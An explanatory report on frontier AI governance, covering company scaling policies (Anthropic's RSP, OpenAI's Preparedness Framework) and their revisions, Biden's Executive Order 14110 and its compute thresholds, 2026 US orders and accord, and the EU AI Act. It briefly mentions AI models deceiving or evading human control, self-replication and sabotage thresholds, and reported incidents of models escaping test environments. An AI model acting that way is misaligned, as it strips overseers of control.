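Greenwood reported that 95% of likely voters in a survey for the foundation of the political consultants' trade association called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Republican sponsors paid for 81% of the ads in the October count and Democratic sponsors for 12%. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, attributed this to the Republican party's more favourable view of AI, though Rogelberg noted that attitudes were changing even among Republicans.

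Ridout also doubted that recognising a fake is enough. Voters may know that a video is AI-generated and still absorb its false claim, or they may stop believing anything, even what is true. A better watermark would not help with the first problem, and it might help with the second only if genuine videos carried proof of their origin often enough for people to expect it.

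## What did companies say they would do if a model became dangerous?

In late 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI set out when they would stop training a model or hold back its release. Under their policies, if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must put certain safeguards in place before it continues training or releases the model. For example, if a model can help a biology student make a deadly virus, the company must first protect the weights from thieves and stop users from getting that help. Three years later both companies still have such policies, but Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do, and OpenAI has stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk.

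People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on an if-then rule, because it requires fairly little of a company until the danger appears. But the rule won't take effect if the tests miss a dangerous ability.

### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic (2023) limited its Responsible Scaling Policy to catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories. Because a model could be stolen, each level had separate safeguards for possessing a model and for using it.

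| Level | What the model can do | Safeguards for possessing it | Safeguards for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing catastrophic, like a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2, which included Claude 2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of much use | Security against opportunistic thieves, tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usual practice in 2023, such as trained refusals and classifiers |
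| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive alone | Security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists and make theft expensive for states | Experts try to get catastrophic help from the product and fail |
| ASL-4 | Anthropic promised a definition before it trained an ASL-3 model | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

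To decide whether a model raised the risk of misuse, Anthropic compared it with search engines and textbooks, but not with other companies' language models. In 2023, it reasoned that a competitor's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. It also counted any ability that someone could unlock with extra training for less than 1% of the original training cost. Someone who stole a model could almost certainly remove its trained refusals for that amount, so training a model to refuse could not keep it out of ASL-3.

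Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a company that gets twice as much out of the same chips has doubled it. The tests were supposed to give a warning early enough that effective compute would have to grow another sixfold before a model became dangerous.

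Suppose the warning sign appears at an effective compute of *T*, so that the danger starts at 6*T*. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below *T* and finds nothing. The model then fails the next test, just below 4*T*, before it reaches 6*T*. If Anthropic tested only at every eightfold increase, the model could pass the danger point between two tests.

This calculation holds only if the buffer is sixfold, and nobody knew how to measure that. Anthropic (2026) lists the problem among the shortfalls of the policy's first year. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and the company relied on rough predictions instead.

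If a test gave a warning and the safeguards for possessing an ASL-3 model were ready, training could continue. If not, Anthropic had to pause and find out how dangerous the model was:

- If the test had been too cautious, the company could write a better one, update the policy and resume.
- If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait for the safeguards.
- If the model had already passed it, Anthropic had to lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them.

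Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. However, its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and Anthropic could loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe.

### OpenAI's scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses a scorecard to rate each of four categories of risk as low, medium, high or critical. One category, CBRN, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

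| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive, for example twice as fast | Finds and develops valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human help | Does this for software of every kind, or plans and carries out new attacks from a general goal |
| CBRN | Helps experts create a known threat | Helps people with basic training create a known threat, or an expert develop a new one | Helps anyone create a known threat, or an expert develop a highly dangerous new one |
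| Persuasion | Is as persuasive as ordinary human writing | Is as persuasive as someone who can change a whole country's opinion | Can persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests |
| Model autonomy | Completes chains of tasks and acquires resources | Does open-ended research that is a significant step towards improving itself | Survives and copies itself in the outside world, or does AI research entirely alone |

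OpenAI gave a model two scores in each category, one before safeguards and one after. For the score before safeguards, testers also used versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, to see the worst the model could do. OpenAI could release a model only if all its scores after safeguards were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were all high or lower. If a model scored high before safeguards, OpenAI also had to tighten security against theft. OpenAI planned to test each time effective compute more than doubled, while Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase. But OpenAI set no buffer like Anthropic's and relied on forecasts to get safeguards ready in time.

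A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff would review the evidence and recommend what to do. The chief executive or a delegate would make the decision, without the group if necessary, and the board could reverse it. This left the first decision with the person under perhaps the most commercial pressure to release the model. OpenAI also promised outside audits of its scores, at intervals set by the advisory group or when the leadership or board asked. Its example of how this would work included the condition "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

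### One model under both policies

Suppose that in early 2024 a half-trained model could guide someone with one introductory biology course through making a known pathogen, but could not help them design a new one.

Anthropic would probably have classified the model as ASL-3. It would have had to stop training unless the weights were already safe from criminals and terrorists, and it would have had to define ASL-4 before continuing. OpenAI would have rated the model "high" on CBRN risk before safeguards. It would also have had to tighten security, but it could have kept training, because only a "critical" score restricted development.

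Anthropic said that before releasing a dangerous model, it would have world-class experts spend at least many dozens of hours on each type of threat, trying to get seriously useful help from the finished product with its filters on. If they succeeded, Anthropic could not release it. OpenAI would have to lower the model's risk score to medium before release, a level that still allowed the product to give meaningful help to experts. Either company might instead offer the model to a small group of vetted researchers.

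If further training had made the model able to help anyone at all, OpenAI would have scored it critical and had to stop development until safeguards brought the score back down to high. Anthropic's response is less clear because it would have depended on the definition of ASL-4, which the company had not yet written.

The policies differ most for a model whose only unusual ability is political persuasion. OpenAI's policy would have barred the company from releasing such a model if its risk score was high. Anthropic's safety levels would not have applied, because the company dealt with misinformation separately.

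### What seven companies told the British government

Britain wanted other developers to write similar policies before the Bletchley summit. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas on which it asked companies to publish theirs:

1. responsible capability scaling
2. model evaluations and red teaming
3. model reporting and information sharing
4. security controls, including for weights
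5. ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
6. identifiers of AI-generated material
7. research on the risks of AI
8. preventing and monitoring misuse
9. controls and audits of training data.

The UK Government described responsible capability scaling as a plan in which a developer would decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify, and at what level of dangerous ability it would slow down or pause. The government said companies could use its own list of safety practices in whatever way suited their models.

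Six companies published on 27 October, and Inflection joined them late. Their answers differed a good deal in emphasis:

| Company | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Detailed answers on security, drawing on existing practice |
| Anthropic | Its Responsible Scaling Policy, with the promise to pause |
| Google DeepMind | Google's experience and security systems, with help in making a bioweapon as one example of a danger |
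| Inflection | Red teaming and security for a "personal AI" that could be a companion for years |
| Meta | A defence of open models, and objections to parts of the request |
| Microsoft | Security, with no mention of biological, nuclear or catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI | A new team to track catastrophic risks, and a policy still to come |

Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was adopting its policy unilaterally but wanted every frontier developer to have one. OpenAI preferred the name "risk-informed development" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it much larger in scale. It also argued that evidence on catastrophic risk was too new for fixed estimates, so it would keep updating them. OpenAI planned to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

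Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought none of the policies was close to adequate. He ranked Anthropic's first, slightly ahead of OpenAI's, and Meta's last. Reviewers at a Cambridge research centre judged only whether the answers met the government's request, and they also ranked Anthropic first and Meta last. Neither ranking included Inflection.

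Soares objected to policies under which companies would keep building stronger models unless a test gave a warning. He thought they should stop unless they had a very good reason to continue. His objection depends largely on his belief that any step towards AI smarter than people carries an unacceptable risk, a belief the companies did not share.

Soares's other main criticism, which doesn't depend on that belief, was that the government had not asked for independent risk assessment, so the public had only the companies' word that they were being careful enough. He proposed a panel of actuaries to estimate how much risk each company was imposing and help decide whether it should be allowed to continue. Their estimates would be very rough, because actuaries usually work from records of past losses and there are none for an AI catastrophe. But the actuaries would have less reason than the companies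 to understate the risk.

He also asked what would happen if a careful company's tests showed warning signs while smaller groups were not far behind. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a good answer in 2023, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 mainly because of this problem.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's first revisions were fairly small. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and acknowledged finishing one round of tests three days late. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state develop weapons.

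On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements so that safeguards no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had placed under ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need that level, but could no longer rule this out. The timing looks bad, although few companies could reliably stop sophisticated insiders.

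Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the promise to pause, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the most significant update so far.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are in the list for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened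 yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is reasonable if competitors are close behind and less careful. But it reverses Anthropic's position in 2023, when the company refused to measure its models against other companies' because it feared a race to the bottom. Anthropic can now justify going ahead partly because other companies' models are already dangerous, if its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve.

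*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, replied to such criticism that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if competitors made no similar promises. It accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought it more honest to withdraw the promise openly than to break it quietly later, but he saw little left except the company's own judgement that the benefits exceed the risks.

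Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19
- being in a position to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
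- automating or dramatically speeding up research, especially on AI itself.

Under the 2023 policy, experts had to probe the risks of cyberattacks and of nuclear and radiological weapons before an ASL-3 release, but there is no separate threshold for any of these today. "Catastrophic" now generally refers to threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, a much higher bar than thousands of deaths.

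Anthropic still promises to delay in one case. If it has, or will soon have, a model that passes the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead.

Other parts of the policy are stricter than before. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. This is the closest the policy comes to the independent assessment Soares wanted, but the reviewer cannot stop a release.

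METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report shows what an outside reviewer can add. The research threshold is met if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. For example, if models had been improving ninefold a year in effective compute, they would have to improve 81-fold. Anthropic's report put the speed-up at less than twofold. METR read the unredacted version and calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026). In the same example, that would be about 76-fold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had passed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

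On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the research threshold. It based this on forecasts about future models, not on anything a current model had done. Zinner points out that some of those forecasts are secret, so outsiders can't check the decision. The 2023 policy required a pause when a model neared a new level, until the safeguards were ready. Under the current policy, meeting the research threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as ambitious security research and close monitoring of its own AI development. It commits Anthropic to a delay only if the company is clearly in the lead.

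Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wrote on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay in training as well. This is good evidence that a company can be willing to slow down without a rule forcing it to. But Anthropic can end this pause when it likes, whereas the 2023 policy set out what had to be in place first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

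### What OpenAI stopped tracking

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework. The main group of risks in the new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, but no longer nuclear and radiological threats. Autonomous replication moved to a second group, for risks that OpenAI is still learning how to test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI also dropped the low and medium ratings. A model rated high now needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated critical also needs them during development.

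OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the risks it tracks drew the most attention, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) put it in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, and it argued that persuasion did not qualify. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced. He accepted that society has to deal with many forms of persuasion, but pointed out that OpenAI itself had described a model at the critical level as one that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests. Such a model would surely be a severe danger. OpenAI's case is stronger for ordinary political persuasion, where the harm is gradual and hard to measure.

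OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the revision focuses more sharply on the most important risks and strengthens the requirements for safeguards. One critic agreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version was clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and better on the risks of using a model inside the company. But the critic did not consider it much of a commitment, because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its own promises depend on competitors too.

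OpenAI first applied its high-level biological safeguards in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. Like Anthropic two months earlier, OpenAI acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies had planned to add safeguards when testing showed a dangerous ability, but they added them once testing could no longer rule it out.

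### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That is far less harm than either company's policy described. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from January 2027.

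The companies have mostly responded with separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The new document has a section on harmful manipulation, so OpenAI again covers something close to persuasion, probably because the European code does.

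SB 53 does not set capability thresholds or require anyone to pause. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Amodei has proposed a stricter law, with compulsory testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

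## What did the US executive order require, and of which models?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 turned some of the promises companies had made to the White House into legal duties. Only developers of models trained with compute above a very high threshold had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. They did not have to pass a test or hold back a model that did badly. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

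The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Nearly all of it is instructions to government agencies, and the duties on companies take up about two pages.

### Which models counted as dangerous

The order's name for a dangerous model is a "dual-use foundation model". To meet the definition, a model needed at least tens of billions of parameters, which is another word for weights. Its developer had to have trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word. It also had to be useful in a wide range of contexts, and to be very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

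- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many possible targets
- evading human control through deception or concealment.

The last danger was missing from the list that companies had agreed to test for in July.

The order's definition included models whose safeguards kept users from reaching a dangerous ability, as well as models that someone could easily modify to gain one. This was sensible, since anyone who steals a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals.

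However, the definition was hard to apply before a model was trained, because nobody could know exactly what the model would be able to do. The order left the Commerce Department to set technical criteria for which models companies had to report, and provided interim criteria based on compute.

### What companies had to report

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring developers to report, on an ongoing basis:

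- what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them
- how the model did in red teaming, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance on red teaming. Until then, companies had to report the results of "any" tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, self-replication and the use of tools to influence real or virtual events. A company that had not tested its model for biological weapons risks apparently did not have to report anything about them.

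A president generally can't impose duties on private companies without a law that authorises them. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. It is best known for making factories fill government orders first, but it also lets the government demand information from companies, which made a reporting duty easier to justify than a licensing requirement or a ban.

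Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. For cloud providers, the order only told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make them report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) overstates this when it describes the order as making cloud providers share critical information with the government.

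### Where the order drew the line

Under the interim criteria, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that had a fast enough network and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Running constantly at that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in nearly 12 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

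A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

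Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in July 2024. Its training compute is about

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

or 38% of the American line. Meta could have trained the same model on 41 trillion tokens before it had to report it. The model is well above the 10^25 line that the EU chose for its own rules.

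The threshold for biological data is low enough to cover much smaller models. A model with 7 billion parameters would cross it after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens of biological data, even though it has fewer than the "tens of billions" of parameters in the definition.

The general threshold could also exclude a model that met every part of the definition. Suppose the model in the previous section, which could guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, was due to finish training at 6 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies would have called for precautions, but neither company would have had to tell the government.

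### Compute as a measure of danger

More compute generally makes a model more capable, but how much more depends on the training methods. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed for this in 2023 by counting effective compute, while the order counted raw operations. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later. A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations would then exclude models far more capable than those it was meant to cover. The order partly addressed this by requiring the Commerce Department to update its criteria regularly.

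By 2026 some of the best models were below the order's interim reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He was responding to OpenAI, which had published similar internal data the month before. If the order and its interim threshold had still applied, Anthropic would not have had to report most of those models.

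The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, according to the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). backslashN thought this was very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon come from clusters too small to be monitored. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. That seems right, so the disclosure doesn't show that the most capable models can now be trained below the threshold.

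A compute threshold also has problems unrelated to better methods. Like the White House promises, it misses specialised tools such as the drug-discovery program, which surely used far too little compute to count. It can also miss an existing open-weight model that someone fine-tunes for a dangerous purpose, because fine-tuning adds very little compute. And it will cover some large models that turn out to be harmless.

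The compute threshold still works fairly well as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A company can calculate training compute before there is a model to test. The figure is also hard to dispute, and the threshold leaves out universities and small firms, which can't afford enough compute to come near it.

How accurate the compute threshold needs to be depends on what happens to the models above it. Under the order, a company whose harmless model crossed the threshold had to file reports, which is a minor burden, so the government could have set the threshold much lower. If the order had instead banned models above the threshold, banning harmless ones by mistake would have done serious damage, and compute would have been too rough a measure to be a good basis for the rule.

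Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs instead of dropping it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That expectation makes the proposal more credible, but the efficiency claim also flatters Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it while developers keep their compute secret.

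Developers are also discussing measures that track a model's ability more closely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before fine-tuning. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pre-training loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so it could miss dangerous skills learned at that stage.

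### What the order told agencies to do

Much of the rest of the order deals mainly with software that sorts people, such as programs that screen tenants or job applicants, and with how the government uses AI. It has little to do with generative models. The main exception is Section 4.5, on labelling synthetic content.

The section on **biological synthesis** is probably the best designed. Someone who got the recipe for a virus from a chatbot might still need to order the DNA from a company that makes it. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework that encouraged such companies to screen their orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to require the researchers they funded to buy only from companies that followed the framework. The Department of Homeland Security was to test whether the screening worked. This guardrail relied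 on the government's spending power and applied whichever model the recipe came from, including a downloaded one. But a company with few government-funded customers had much less reason to comply.

On bias, the order mostly told agencies to apply existing civil rights law to AI. The Labor Department had to publish guidance on AI in hiring by federal contractors, and the housing department had to do the same for tenant screening. The health department had to publish a plan for automated decisions about public benefits, covering how people could appeal to a human reviewer. The attorney general had to give the president a report on AI in sentencing, parole and police surveillance, among other uses.

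The privacy section required the White House budget office to examine the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers. It also required NIST to write guidelines on differential privacy, a technique for publishing facts about a group while limiting what can be learned about any one person. The section did not limit the personal data that developers could use for training.

The order required the president's economic advisers to study the effects of AI on jobs and the Labor Department to suggest good practices for employers. The department also had to make clear that employers who use AI to monitor their staff must still pay them for every hour worked, as the law already required.

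The order could only encourage independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to use their powers, because its definition of an agency excludes them. This weakened the sections on consumers and competition, where those regulators handle much of the regulation.

### What outlived the order

Agencies had almost 15 months to carry out their instructions, and they published a good deal in that time. The main results fared differently after the revocation:

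| Subject | Before January 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers | The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun requiring them. Commerce proposed a permanent rule that September. | The duty lost its basis while the rule was still a proposal. |
| Testing | Commerce set up an AI Safety Institute, and NIST published guidance on the risks of generative AI. | Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. |
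| DNA orders | The science office published its framework in April 2024. | Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it in May 2025. |
| Government use of AI | The budget office told agencies in March 2024 to appoint chief AI officers and manage the risks. | A new memorandum in April 2025 replaced the old one but kept the officers. |

Revoking the order did not automatically cancel what agencies had already published. But three days later, Trump signed another order directing officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend or withdraw whatever conflicted with the new policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the new order's purpose as reversing "harmful Biden Administration AI policies".

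The 10^26 threshold has outlasted the order. California's SB 53 uses it to define a frontier model, and 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic called the threshold a starting point for regulation when it supported the bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against differing state laws, which The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime." An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

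### Federal policy in late 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration returned to the testing of frontier models, but made it voluntary for companies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, uses a classified test of a model's cyber abilities instead of a compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government early access to these models for up to 30 days, and work with it to select trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who also get early access.

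Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days rather than 30. The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to the other trusted partners, which may happen before publication, although news reports described them as the 30 days before publication. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw a sharp change of direction. The administration did change direction, since it had spent its first year removing rules and was now asking to examine models before release. But the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

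Testing a model's abilities is better in principle than counting the operations used to train it, because a test would catch a highly efficient model that falls below a compute threshold. But testing can't begin until the model exists, and this test covers only one of the three dangers in Biden's definition. Its threshold is also classified, so outsiders can't check it, whereas anyone could read the number in the 2023 order.

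On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. He made it the federal government's official term the same day, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the first White House promises in 2023, did not sign the accord. xAI had not signed those earlier promises.

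| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biology, until Commerce set other criteria | Those that reach a classified level of cyber ability | Frontier models |
| Main dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, models that break into systems unprompted |
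| What companies do | Report training plans, security and test results | Give the government early access | Monitor their models, check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee it all |
| Binding? | Yes | No | No |

The accord's requirement for an outside auditor goes further than anything in the promises of 2023. The accord also addresses models that break into systems, following several incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI got out of their test environments. Biden's order, though, entitled the government to information from developers, while the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of eventually making its measures law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

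## What did the European Union agree for general-purpose models?

On 8 December 2023 the European Union agreed to put lasting legal duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. Each company would have to document its models, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Companies with the most powerful models would also have to identify and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and protect those models from attackers. The duties have applied since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later, and in late November 2026 it was still only asking companies for information.

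### A law about uses, and models with no fixed use

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and classified AI systems by their intended use. Its draft banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and set strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Most other systems faced few requirements or none.

GPT-4 has no purpose in this sense. If a small firm used it to build a tool for ranking job applicants, the 2021 approach would require the firm to show that the training data were suitable, although it had never seen them. OpenAI had the data and could change the weights, but the strict duties would not obviously apply to it because it would have sold a model, not a recruitment tool. The draft offered even less protection against somebody who asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen, because no high-risk product is involved.

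The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to its *Council of EU* (2022). ChatGPT had been released six days earlier. The Parliament significantly updated the proposal on 14 June 2023 because of the growing use of generative AI, as CICERO's *AI Act* notes. Its version would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before release. Developers of generative models would also have had to build in safeguards against producing illegal content, which would have made filters like DALL·E 3's a legal requirement. The final chapter on general-purpose models does not include the duty to build in these safeguards.

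### The dispute over self-regulation

In November 2023, less than three weeks before the last round of talks, France, Germany and Italy opposed statutory rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they asked instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would have to write model cards, short descriptions of a model similar to the system cards OpenAI was already publishing. A code would bind the companies that signed it, but with no penalties at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*.

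The three governments argued that the risks lie in the applications of AI rather than in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. The original draft followed the same logic. They also objected to writing "untested norms" into law, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. France and Germany also had companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were trying to catch up with much larger American competitors and lobbied against strict rules.

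Critics replied that a code with no outside checks or penalties would be only a statement of good intentions. AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern on 28 November. Another problem was that a flaw in a model passes into every product built on it, and often only the model's developer can find or fix it.

The argument about applications is fairly good for recruitment, where the same model may be harmless in one product and discriminatory in another. It is poor for the pathogen, because the only company between the model and the person misusing it is the one that runs the chatbot, usually the developer. The worry about untested rules has held up better. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, one reason it gave was the late arrival of technical standards, though these were for high-risk systems, not models.

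The final talks began at 3pm on 6 December, and by the first break, 22 hours later, the negotiators had settled the question of foundation models. The news service Agence Europe reported that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed", and on the main point it did, because the duties are binding. But the three governments got part of what they wanted, since codes remained the usual way for a company to show that it complies, and the heavier duties cover only a few models.

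### The two tiers

The duties in the law as it now stands are these:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
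| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
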